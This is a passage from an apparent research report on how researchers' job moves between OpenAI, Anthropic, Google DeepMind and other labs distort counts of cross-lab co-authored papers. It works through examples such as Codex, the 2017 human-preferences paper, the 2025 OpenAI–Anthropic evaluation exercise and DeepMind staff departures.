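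The current figure for Codex is probably much lower than 255, because many of the other authors must have left OpenAI too. As a rough estimate, if SignalFire's two-year retention rate of 67% had applied steadily from July 2021 to December 2026, about 18 of the 53 would still be at OpenAI. With four authors at Anthropic, there would be 72 pairs. If five of the 35 who left had also gone to Anthropic, there would be 18 × 9 = 162 pairs, but none of these numbers measures work the two companies did together.

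Dividing a paper's credit among its authors makes the Codex error look smaller. Anthropic's four authors out of 58 give it about 7% of the credit, compared with 91% for OpenAI and 2% for Zipline. This is a sensible way to keep one long author list from dominating a total. Cottier and colleagues instead gave every company on a paper full credit for the paper and its citations. They left Anthropic out of their publication rankings because it was too new, but under their rule Codex would have counted as a whole Anthropic paper.

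They defended full credit by saying it made little difference, since only 3.6% of the publications in their dataset involved more than one of the selected companies. That is reasonable for ranking companies by output. But someone studying cooperation has only that 3.6%, about 2,400 of 66,175 publications, as evidence, and all the mistakes about movers would be in those publications.

Long author lists distort pair counts even more than they distort shares of credit. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", on which two labs really did work together, has three Google–OpenAI author pairs. Codex has 212 cross-lab pairs, so it appears to show about 70 times as much cooperation. Dividing by the number of possible pairs helps. "Concrete Problems" has six authors, who can form 15 pairs, so its three are 20% of the total. Codex has 58 authors, who can form 58 × 57 / 2 = 1,653 pairs, so its 212 are about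 13%. The real collaboration now scores higher, but Codex still gets 13% when it should get zero, because scaling the count doesn't correct affiliations taken from the wrong date.

### How a database handles the notes

Many large counts take their affiliations from a database. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly papers, stores the affiliation text supplied with each paper and matches it to known institutions. In 2023 Cottier and colleagues found that this matching worked badly for OpenAI. Searching the stored text for the company's name produced 236 works, but only 81 had OpenAI's institution label. For DeepMind, the figures were 1,182 and 801. The record for the GPT-3 paper at first did not mention OpenAI.

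The worst error Cottier and colleagues found involved a job move. The 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition system, listed no company affiliations. When a journal reprinted it in 2017, coauthor Ilya Sutskever was at OpenAI, and OpenAlex credited the reprint to OpenAI. The record also mixed up the authors' affiliations, listing Sutskever under Google and Geoffrey Hinton under OpenAI. A count of shared papers would have included a link between Google and OpenAI based on research done before OpenAI existed. The reprint had 18,199 citations, enough to distort OpenAI's totals, so Cottier's team deleted it from their data.

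They then corrected OpenAI's record by hand, collecting titles from OpenAI's research page and finding the matching works. They gave an OpenAI label to any author whose stored text mentioned the company or who had an OpenAI affiliation on another paper in the dataset. This added 82 works and raised OpenAI's citations from about 13,000 to 20,000.

The test based on an author's other papers would help with Codex, since it could restore the OpenAI label for people like Amodei who had published there before. For "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the test could wrongly give Amodei an OpenAI label for work he did at Google, because he later published at OpenAI. The test suits a study of how much OpenAI published, but it is risky in a study of who worked with whom.

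OpenAlex has used a new program to match affiliations to institutions since September 28, 2026, according to *Raw affiliation strings*, a page of its documentation. The program can assign no institution, one or several to each affiliation, and its assignments are exactly right for 89% of a random sample, up from 73% for the previous version.

Accurate matching still doesn't settle what to do with Codex. The full note for the four Anthropic authors contains the names of both companies, so the result depends on how much of it the program receives and which names it keeps:

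- If it keeps only Anthropic, the count is 212.
- If it keeps only OpenAI, the count is zero.
- If it keeps every company in the notes, all 58 authors have an OpenAI label and four also have an Anthropic label. Those four pair with 54 others, making 216, and with one another, making six more, for a total of 222.

A program that recognised every name correctly would therefore give the highest count. Chen and colleagues added the sentence about OpenAI to explain where they did the work. A program that treats it as a second address would count ten extra pairs.

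The InstructGPT note is harder for software to use because it identifies people by initials, "AA" and "PC". A program that attached the whole note to both authors would wrongly place Christiano at Anthropic and Askell at the Alignment Research Center. If it also kept them under the OpenAI heading, it would count 37 OpenAI–Anthropic pairs, about twice the correct figure for release. A program that ignored the note would count no such pairs.

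OpenAlex preserves the original text and lets users search for words that appear near each other. An analyst could search for "while at" near a lab's name and check the results by hand. That should catch footnotes like the one on Codex, if it reached OpenAlex along with the authors' names.

Improvements to the database can also affect trends. OpenAlex warns that its institution counts keep changing, mostly upward, as its matching gets better. If an analyst downloads the data before and after such a change, the number of papers shared by two labs may rise without any new shared papers.

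### Whether the authors kept contributing after they left

Kaplan's star and Christiano's place among the primary authors may mean that they kept working on these papers from their new jobs. If so, the projects did involve more than one organisation. Relations were friendly, at least in public. In OpenAI's announcement of the departures, chief executive Sam Altman said he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship" with Amodei and his co-founders.

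Chen and colleagues collected the training data for Codex in May 2020, about seven months before OpenAI announced Amodei's departure, and published the paper a little over six months after the announcement. Some of the research clearly took place after he left, because they compared Codex with GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which other developers released in 2021. Without the footnotes, an analyst could not tell from these dates whether Amodei did most of his share of the work before or after leaving.

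Other details on the page point to OpenAI alone. All four contact addresses are there. In the acknowledgements, Chen and colleagues thank GitHub for partnering on Copilot and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, for supporting the training, but they do not thank Anthropic. That omission can't prove that Anthropic played no part, but they were willing to credit other companies for their help. The count leaves out GitHub and Microsoft because no authors are listed under their names, yet it includes 212 pairs with Anthropic, which apparently did not take part.

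InstructGPT is a better example of influence from Anthropic. Ouyang and colleagues wanted their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and took that wording from a 2021 paper that Askell and others published at Anthropic. They also called her research there "concurrent work", separate from their own. Her thinking at Anthropic helped to shape how OpenAI presented its project after she had left. But OpenAI could take the wording from the published paper without any arrangement between the companies, and an ordinary citation already records the influence.

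The footnotes are strong evidence about where the work took place, because they come from people who knew the projects and no other source contradicts them. But they are very short, with no departure dates or breakdown of who did which tasks. They do not rule out that Kaplan commented on a draft or answered a former colleague's question. It is also unclear from them whether Anthropic had to approve its employees' names on a rival's paper.

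A few comments on a draft would not change an author's affiliation at the time of the work, but a larger contribution would. If Kaplan were the only author who had done most of his work on Codex at Anthropic, he would form a pair with each of his 57 coauthors at OpenAI, and the count would rise from zero to 57. That is 19 times the figure for "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and it would depend entirely on how one person divided his time. A dated record of each author's contributions could settle this, but the Codex acknowledgements give neither the contributions nor the dates.

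## OpenAI with DeepMind (2017) and with Anthropic (2025): cooperation between the labs themselves

The labels on the Codex paper need correcting because they credit Anthropic with a project that OpenAI ran alone. But too broad a correction would also erase real cooperation. In 2017 OpenAI published a joint paper with DeepMind, which Google then owned but ran separately from Google Brain, and that paper's label is misleading. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models but did not produce a joint paper.

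### A third institution on the 2017 title page

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. The title page of the version they presented at a conference that December lists Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind. It lists the remaining author, Tom Brown, at Google Brain, with the footnote "Work done while at OpenAI."

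Google Brain therefore appears on the paper only because Brown changed jobs. The three listed affiliations form three institution pairs, of which only OpenAI–DeepMind reflects joint work. Brown's move also lowers the number of author pairs counted between those two labs. Each had three people on the project, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 pairs, but the paper lists only two people under OpenAI, which reduces the count to 2 × 3 = 6.

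The current version of the preprint, from February 2023, lists a personal email address for Brown but no employer. This removes the false link to Google Brain but does not restore the three missing pairs.

| Affiliations used | Brown's employer | Institution pairs | OpenAI–DeepMind author pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the work | OpenAI | 1 | 9 |
| Conference labels | Google Brain | 3 | 6 |
| Preprint labels, 2023 version | None | 1 | 6 |

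Email addresses would also mislead an analyst. The three DeepMind authors used google.com addresses, and so did Brown in the conference version. A program that assigned employers by email domain would count four authors at Google and two at OpenAI, which makes eight pairs across the two companies. That is close to the correct nine, but two of the eight wrongly pair Brown with his own colleagues at OpenAI.

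Anyone who collects the conference's author list with a script gets "Google Brain" for Brown without the footnote. The footnote is reliable, because DeepMind independently listed him at OpenAI when it announced the work.

### What OpenAI and DeepMind announced

In DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, published on June 12, 2017, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) called the paper "the first results from our collaboration" with OpenAI. A closing note describes an "ongoing collaboration" and names three people at each lab, including Brown at OpenAI.

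OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) followed a day later. It credits DeepMind's safety team, names the same three DeepMind researchers and says the two organizations planned to keep working together on long-term safety. Its listed authors are Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray. Ray is not an author of the paper, so the two author lists differ, as they did with OpenAI's 2016 announcement.

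Consistent with both announcements, Christiano and colleagues' acknowledgements thanked OpenAI and DeepMind "for supporting and encouraging this collaboration". This is better evidence of cooperation than two listed affiliations because it shows that both employers knew about the project and backed it. None of these texts describes how the researchers divided the work, so they don't show whether the two labs contributed equally.

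The plan to continue working together also led to a 2018 paper on learning from preferences and demonstrations, by Leike, Legg, Amodei and three others. Leike was still at DeepMind then, and Amodei was at OpenAI. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023), a later paper on the same subject, cites it.

### Jan Leike joined OpenAI after working with it

Leike's later career could make the 2017 paper look like a product of job moves. Filan (2023), in the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, says he spent four years at DeepMind and joined OpenAI in early 2021. By July 2023 he was co-leading OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He moved to Anthropic in May 2024 and now co-leads its Alignment Science team.

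Leike wrote the paper at DeepMind and joined OpenAI about three and a half years after its release, so the link did not come from a job move.

The earlier cooperation may have helped bring about Leike's move to OpenAI. He had written at least two papers with OpenAI researchers on the subject OpenAI later hired him to work on, so they knew his work and he was familiar with their way of working.

The timing fits that explanation less well. Leike arrived as his three former coauthors at OpenAI were leaving. Their departures may have opened the job he took, whether or not he had worked with them. His move to Anthropic reunited him with Amodei and Brown, but that was seven years after the joint paper. One career is not enough to show which explanation is right, and Filan's introduction gives no reason for the move.

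Looking up the authors' employers after these moves gives odd results. If Martic and Legg were both still at DeepMind in mid-2021, the paper would have had two OpenAI–DeepMind author pairs, each made up of Leike and one of his former DeepMind colleagues. All three people who had represented OpenAI on the project had left the company. After Leike's next move, the count would have fallen to zero, and the paper would have linked DeepMind to Anthropic instead.

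### Why a check for shared employers needs dates

An obvious way to correct for job moves is to set aside every author who had already worked at both labs, then see whether each lab still has an author on the paper. This shared-employer check would work well on Codex, where all four Anthropic authors had come from OpenAI. Setting them aside leaves no Anthropic authors, so the false link disappears.

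The word "already" is essential because it keeps later jobs out of the check. The human-preferences paper has six authors, and in June 2017 none is known to have worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, so the check removes no one and all nine pairs remain. If an analyst instead used complete careers up to 2026, Leike would appear to have worked at both. Setting him aside because of a job he took years later would leave three people at OpenAI and two at DeepMind, or six pairs, and lose a third of the evidence.

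Grouping DeepMind with Google makes the mistake larger. Amodei worked at Google Brain before OpenAI, and Brown went there after OpenAI, so a check that ignores dates would exclude both of them as well as Leike. That would leave only Christiano at OpenAI and Martic and Legg on the other side, reducing the nine pairs to two.

The paper still counts as shared under even this crude version of the check because it had several authors at each lab. Many papers have fewer. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021), for example, had one author at Google and one at OpenAI. If either had later moved to the other's lab, a check without dates would have deleted the link.

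### What OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to in 2025

By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were competing directly for customers and staff, so their work together is better evidence of how commercial rivals cooperate than OpenAI's 2017 project with DeepMind.

That summer each lab ran its own internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Its tests covered whether models obey the right instructions when instructions conflict, whether users can trick them into breaking their rules, how often they invent facts, and whether they scheme or lie.

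OpenAI accessed the Claude models through a public API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers over the internet. Neither lab had to hand over a model, but both relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the models, because these would have interfered with the tests.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* describes the arrangement as "special API access" to versions of the models with fewer safeguards, which sounds like more than the public API access OpenAI describes. Both descriptions can be true if the testers used the public API with some of the surrounding filters switched off, and OpenAI's wording is more precise.

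The labs worked in parallel more than they worked together. OpenAI used its existing tests with few changes and had developed most of its scheming scenarios against its own smaller models, so it warned readers against exact comparisons between the two companies' systems. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes "simultaneous alignment assessments", which fits the work better than OpenAI's "joint evaluation".

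It was still cooperation, because each company let a competitor test its models with some protections relaxed and publish the faults it found. OpenAI thanked the Anthropic researchers and said their tests had identified several areas where its models needed improvement.

The cooperation was narrow, and the two companies were still competing that summer. TechCrunch reported that shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's API access, saying OpenAI had broken Anthropic's ban on using Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said the cutoff was unrelated to the tests and that he expected competition to stay fierce. Nicholas Carlini, who had moved to Anthropic since co-writing "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" while at Google, said he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

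### Two reports and no joint paper

Both companies published the results on their blogs on August 27, 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported. Each lab published its own findings about the other's models. OpenAI links to Anthropic's report and advises people to read both, but its own report lists only "OpenAI" as its author.

The exercise adds nothing to a count of papers shared by the two labs. It produces no author pairs, because OpenAI's report names no individual authors, and no institution pairs, because each report belongs to one company. A count based on printed labels would therefore include the 212 false pairs from Codex but miss an exercise that both companies organised four years later.

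A database could add the missing link by accident. Both reports have the main title "Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise", and OpenAI's adds the subtitle "OpenAI Safety Tests". A program that ignored subtitles when removing duplicates might merge the two into one document from two labs. The database would then record one institution pair, which fairly describes what happened, although the labs published no joint document.

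Researchers from several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, did share a byline that summer on a paper about monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. OpenAI's report mentions the paper. A count of shared papers for 2025 could include it, and so be above zero, but still miss the tests and the exchange of access.

Cooperation without a joint paper continued in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the frontier AI companies had jointly signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Signing a letter requires much less shared work than testing a rival's models, but neither appears in author lists.

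### Signs that a job move does not leave

The 2017 and 2025 projects left evidence beyond the names on a document. The table compares them with Codex.

| Evidence | Human-preferences paper, 2017 | Model tests, 2025 | Codex, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Both labs, a day apart | Both labs, on the same day | OpenAI only, as far as is known |
| Credit to the other lab | Both labs thanked for their support | OpenAI thanked Anthropic's researchers | No thanks to Anthropic |
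| Exchange of access | None recorded | Each lab relaxed safeguards for the other | None recorded |
| People with no earlier job at the other lab | On both sides | OpenAI named no participants | None on Anthropic's side |

Matching statements from both labs are the easiest sign of cooperation to find. In both cases, each lab described the same project and credited the other with part of it. A vague announcement from only one lab would prove little. A researcher who changes jobs may list a new affiliation on a paper, but that alone would not lead two companies to announce a collaboration. The absence of such statements is weaker evidence that labs did not cooperate, since they may prefer to do so quietly.

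Exchanged access is stronger evidence of cooperation between labs, because someone at each company has to approve it and the company takes a risk by granting it. It appears only in the 2025 case, but the 2017 project may not have needed it, since Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an agent on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labour. Two labs can do cheap research together without giving each other access to anything valuable, so a lack of exchanged access should not count against a joint paper.

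The access also has to be mutual, because labs can test a competitor's public models without its help. In October 2025, two months after the joint exercise, Anthropic's blog described a study that used more than 300,000 queries to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The summary mentions no arrangement with the other companies. The blog's index, which runs to July 2026, lists no second exercise with OpenAI.

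Employment histories are most useful when a paper names its authors. In 2017 Martic and Legg were not known to have worked for OpenAI, nor Christiano for DeepMind, so the link between the labs did not depend on anyone who had moved between them. The same test is harder to apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, because former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and others followed them. Leike had left OpenAI fifteen months before the team he co-leads at Anthropic published its half of the 2025 results. The shared-employer check would rightly exclude him and might exclude many of his colleagues. The exercise was still more than a result of past employment, because both companies had to agree to relax their safeguards during the tests.

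## Papers released just after their authors left: OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025

Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024 also affects the count for three papers he had helped write at OpenAI, which came out that June and July. Codex and InstructGPT appeared six months or more after some of their authors had left. These three papers appeared only weeks after Leike left, but by then he had already started work at Anthropic.

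An Anthropic paper from October 2025 lists John Schulman under Thinking Machines Lab. It came out eight months after he left Anthropic, and the dates suggest that much of the work took place after his move, so this may be a different kind of case.

### The break-up of the Superalignment team

OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. On May 14, 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that Sutskever was leaving, and Leike posted "I resigned" the same day, according to Fortune (2024). Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reproduces a May 17 post in which Leike wrote that the previous day had been his last. This report therefore uses May 16 as Leike's departure date and, for lack of a more exact date, May 14 as Sutskever's.

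Also on May 17, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its other research. Leike had joined Anthropic by May 30, when Fortune (2024) covered the move, so he spent at most two weeks between the two labs. Sutskever had founded a startup, Safe Superintelligence, by August 6, when Fortune (2024) reviewed OpenAI's departures.

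The other team members' departures are harder to date. On August 26, Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named eight more people who had left, including Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and Yuri Burda, but gave no individual dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told her that about 30 people had been working on the long-term safety of AI and only about 16 remained. He had quit in April, so he probably learned of many of the later departures second-hand. OpenAI gave no other figure in its statement to Goldman.

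If Kokotajlo was roughly right, these researchers left much faster than OpenAI's staff normally do. If six authors release a paper two months after finishing the work, there are 12 person-months in which someone could leave. At the 67% two-year retention rate that SignalFire found for OpenAI as a whole, the chance that at least one has left by release is 1 − 0.67^(12/24), or about 18%. If 14 of 30 people left at a steady rate over the first eight months of 2024, the chance is 1 − (16/30)^(12/8), or about 61%.

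Both calculations assume that people leave independently, which is a poor assumption for a team that is breaking up. When colleagues leave together, fewer papers are affected, but those papers have more movers. A company-wide retention rate can be badly wrong for one team's papers.

### How the three preprints label people who had left

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding interpretable patterns inside language models. The preprint, posted in June 2024, lists all nine authors under "OpenAI", including Sutskever and Leike, with no note that either had left. Leike had left 16 to 45 days earlier, depending on the day in June, and Sutskever two days before him. Wu is also an author, but he may still have been at OpenAI.

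*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) trained models to point out errors in code. It also lists its six authors under a single "OpenAI" heading, but a dagger beside Leike's name leads to the note "Work done while at OpenAI." Unlike the InstructGPT footnote, which gave the new employers of the people who had left, this note shows only that Leike had gone, so a reader has to look elsewhere to learn that he was at Anthropic.

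Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to write mathematical solutions that are easier to check. Their paper, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, has the same dagger note on three of its six authors: Leike, Burda and Harri Edwards. Burda is on Goldman's list, and the dagger shows that he had left before the paper came out in July, unless it was added in a later revision. Goldman does not mention Edwards. Kirchner, the first author, has no dagger although he had left by August 26, so he probably left after the paper came out.

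OpenAI researchers noted Leike's departure on two papers that summer but not on another. These notes are useful, but a missing note is poor evidence that an author was still at the company.

The table lists the dates and labels for everyone known to have left before release, including Schulman. It uses only the approximate month of each paper, so most of the gaps between departure and release are ranges.

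| Author and paper | Left | Released | Days between | Printed label | Latest known employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, sparse autoencoders | May 14, 2024 (announced) | June 2024 | 18–47 | OpenAI, no note | Safe Superintelligence |
| Leike, sparse autoencoders | May 16, 2024 | June 2024 | 16–45 | OpenAI, no note | Anthropic |
| Leike, LLM Critics | May 16, 2024 | Around July 2024 | About 45–75 | OpenAI, with note | Anthropic |
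| Leike, Prover-Verifier Games | May 16, 2024 | July 2024 | About 45–75 | OpenAI, with note | Anthropic |
| Burda and Edwards, Prover-Verifier Games | Before release, according to the note | July 2024 | Unknown | OpenAI, with note | Unknown |
| Schulman, model specifications | By February 6, 2025 | October 2025 | At least 237 | Thinking Machines Lab, no note | Thinking Machines Lab |

### One resignation, three apparent collaborations

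The affiliations printed on the three OpenAI preprints give no cross-lab pairs, which correctly reflects where the work was done. Listing each author under their employer at release makes all three OpenAI–Anthropic papers. If everyone not known to have left was still at OpenAI, Leike forms seven cross-lab pairs on the sparse autoencoder paper, five on LLM Critics and three on Prover-Verifier Games. The Prover-Verifier Games count would be six if either Burda or Edwards had also joined Anthropic by then, and nine if both had.

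An analyst using researchers' affiliations at the time of release would therefore see a burst of joint safety research between OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2024. The labs would appear to have cooperated because a senior researcher had resigned from OpenAI, publicly accused it of neglecting safety and joined Anthropic.

The shared-employer check corrects this error by excluding Leike, who had worked at both labs by the time the papers came out. Without him, none of the papers has a known Anthropic author. If Burda or Edwards had gone to Anthropic, the check would exclude them for the same reason.

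Sutskever's case is different because he may not have had a new employer when the sparse autoencoder paper appeared. If he had already founded Safe Superintelligence, the paper gains a third lab and eight more author pairs, seven with OpenAI and one with Leike at Anthropic. Otherwise, he had no affiliation at release and forms no pairs. The result could depend on whether the analyst dates a startup from its registration, its announcement or its founder's first day of work.

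### Preprint labels and proceedings labels

Many AI papers appear first as preprints and then in conference proceedings. The release date is the preprint's date. But an analyst who collects papers from conferences, as Yamauchi and Katsurai did, will more easily find the proceedings date, which can be much later.

Gao and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, on April 24, 2025, 343 days after Leike's last day at OpenAI. The proceedings version still lists all nine authors under "OpenAI" and has no note about anyone leaving. Haste might explain the missing note in June 2024, but not ten months later. The authors may have regarded the label as a record of where they did the work, and in that sense it is accurate.

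Using the conference date adds at least one mover, since Wu had left by August 2024. At most six of the authors were then still at OpenAI. The OpenAI–Anthropic count would fall from seven to six or fewer if Wu went elsewhere, but could rise to as many as 12 if he went to Anthropic. The extra ten months make the count less certain and add no information about the project.

A longer lag has a large effect even at OpenAI's ordinary rate of turnover. For a paper with nine authors and 67% retention over two years, the chance that at least one author has left is about 14% after one month and 81% after eleven. Switching from the preprint date to the proceedings date would thus add movers to most papers of this size without any change in what the researchers did.

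An earlier paper from the same team lists its authors' affiliation differently in two versions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studies whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The preprint, submitted on December 14, 2023, five months before the team broke up, lists all 12 authors under "OpenAI". The version for the July 2024 ICML conference lists them under "Superalignment Generalization Team, OpenAI".

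The newer label is more specific but more out of date, because OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team about two months before the conference. Sutskever, Leike and another author, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had left by then. Fortune had already described Aschenbrenner as gone in mid-May. By late August Goldman had added Burns, Kirchner and Wu to the list of departures, so at least half the authors had left. A program matching names might miss Wu, who is "Jeff" on this paper and "Jeffrey" on the sparse autoencoder paper.

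*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* had no authors known to have left OpenAI when its preprint appeared, so the release rule correctly counts no cross-lab pairs. Under the July conference date, Leike would form nine OpenAI–Anthropic pairs if the other nine authors were still at OpenAI. Both versions name only OpenAI, so these pairs would result from the choice of date and not from a change in the printed label.

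### Schulman's name on an Anthropic study

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in the written rules that companies use to shape their models' behaviour. The study covered more than 300,000 queries, and Anthropic described it on its blog in October 2025. The title page lists Andi Peng and Esin Durmus at Anthropic, Jifan Zhang at the Anthropic Fellows Program, Henry Sleight at the research centre Constellation, and Schulman at Thinking Machines Lab.

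Fortune (2025) reported on February 6 that Schulman had left Anthropic for Mira Murati's new company, which did not yet have a public name. Zhang and colleagues do not note that Schulman did his work at Anthropic, whereas the Codex paper included such notes for authors who had changed employers. An analyst who knew only about Schulman's move might assume the two papers were the same kind of case.

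The study also used models released after Schulman had left. Zhang and colleagues tested Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and used Claude Opus 4, released that May, to write many of the test questions and score the answers. Anthropic staff could have used an early version of Claude Opus 4, but they could hardly have tested Grok 4 before its release. At least some of the data collection therefore took place five months or more after Schulman left.

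He may have helped plan the study while still at Anthropic, advised on it later from his new job, or both. Given the dates, his printed affiliation is probably the one he held at the time of the work, but the dates don't show when he contributed.

Even if he did all of it at Thinking Machines Lab, the paper is weak evidence that the two companies cooperated. He is the only author from his company, and the 12 models in the study came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. He may be listed as an author only because his employer let him advise some former colleagues.

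The shared-employer check would remove the link by excluding Schulman, who had worked at both companies. The same step removes a false link from the three OpenAI preprints, but here it probably removes a real one, though more between a person and a lab than between two labs. The check cannot show whether someone finished a project before changing employers or joined it afterwards.

The size of the link depends on whether the analyst counts the Fellows Program as part of Anthropic. Schulman forms two author pairs with Anthropic and the paper has six institution pairs if the program is counted separately, but there are three of each if it is counted as part of the company.

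### Which papers become cross-lab papers

The next table shows whether each of the five papers counts as a cross-lab paper under each set of affiliations.

| Paper | Printed labels | Time of the work | Release | Proceedings date | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-Strong Generalization | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoders | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LLM Critics | No | No | Yes | Not applied | Yes, if a coauthor is still at OpenAI or another rival |
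| Prover-Verifier Games | No | No | Yes | Not applied | Yes, if a coauthor is still at OpenAI or another rival |
| Stress-Testing Model Specs | Yes | Probably | Yes | Not applied | Yes, if a coauthor is still at Anthropic or another rival |

The affiliations printed on the four OpenAI papers all match where the researchers worked when they did the research, so correcting them with career histories would only introduce errors. This depends on OpenAI's habit of printing a researcher's old employer. Codex was an exception and did need the correction.

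Under current affiliations, the first two papers count as cross-lab papers even if everyone else has left OpenAI. With Leike at Anthropic, this holds as long as Sutskever is still at Safe Superintelligence. But they did the work together at OpenAI, and Safe Superintelligence did not exist when the first paper came out.

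## Google DeepMind in 2025 and 2026: delayed papers and many departures

Jan Leike's last three OpenAI papers came out within about eleven weeks of his departure, long enough for him to start work at Anthropic. The wait can be much longer at Google DeepMind, where news reports since 2025 have described a six-month embargo on some papers. By 2026, many of its researchers were also leaving for rivals. The delays and departures both make it more likely that an author changes labs before a paper appears, so DeepMind could seem to be cooperating with companies that were only hiring its staff.

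### Zeki Data's figures on who left

The most detailed figures on these departures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) described Zeki's analysis of 20,900 people at ten companies, based on public information compiled in August 2026. Zeki included research scientists, research engineers and similar technical roles, and left out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. Its sample is therefore closer to the people who write papers than SignalFire's, which covered all employees.

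In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 of these people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two for each one who left. Of the people who had left over the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so 60% went to these three direct rivals.

The ratio could have fallen from 12:1 to 2:1 because more people left, because hiring slowed, or both. If a lab hires 120 people a year and loses 10, the ratio drops to 2:1 if departures rise to 60, but also if hiring falls to 20 and departures stay at 10. In the second case, the lab's papers lose no more authors than before. Slower hiring probably explains part of DeepMind's fall. Its share of the hires that Zeki tracked in Europe, the Middle East and Africa dropped from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, although rivals hiring more could also have reduced that share.

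There are other reasons to treat the figures as approximate. Zeki compiled them in August, before the third quarter ended. Zeki warns that public information may undercount staff, and someone who leaves without updating an online profile may still appear to work at DeepMind. Nolan gives percentages but not the number of leavers, so the margin of error is unknown. Zeki Data (2025) advertises its dataset as the most accurate ever created in its field, and the company has a commercial interest in striking results. Google DeepMind did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

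Leaving out executives also matters for author lists, because a senior scientist's name can appear on many papers. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was both a vice president and an engineering fellow at DeepMind, according to Reuters' *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, so he may fall outside the sample.

### Two counts of the AlphaFold authors

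Jumper won the prize for AlphaFold2, a DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Zeki counted 29 named authors on the AlphaFold2 paper and found that 13 had left DeepMind. The paper actually has more authors, with 34 named in the reference list of *PROTEAN* (2026), a later paper on editing protein structures. Nolan does not explain the difference, but Zeki may have excluded executives such as Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, as it did in its main sample.

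The Financial Times reached a much lower figure than Zeki's 45% (13 out of 29). It found that nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors on the original AlphaFold papers had left the company, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*.

The two counts cover different groups, since the newspaper looked at more than one paper and only at full-time staff. They may also be based on different definitions of leaving. Some AlphaFold researchers moved from DeepMind to Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company also owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and an analyst has to decide whether to count them as having left. Anyone counting shared papers has a similar choice, because listing Isomorphic separately would create a link between two companies with the same owner.

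Timing explains a little of the gap. Oriol Vinyals, an AlphaFold2 author, left in August 2026, after the newspaper had published its figure.

These counts also give a rough rate of departure. If 16 of 29 authors remained about five years after the paper's 2021 release, the yearly exit rate was −ln(16/29)/5, or about 12%. The newspaper's figure implies about 6% a year over the same period. Neither rate is a good guide to any particular year, because departures may have been rare at first and frequent later.

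### The embargo on "strategic" papers

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a passage from the original article that describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers related to generative AI. Two people told the newspaper that researchers also often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

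Nolan reports that DeepMind defended its policy, saying it remained committed to publishing and was updating its rules to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research outside the company. *Shifting Tides*, Joshua Berkowitz's blog post summarising the article, adds that DeepMind said the changes told researchers early what they could publish, which would avoid wasted effort, and that it still released hundreds of papers a year.

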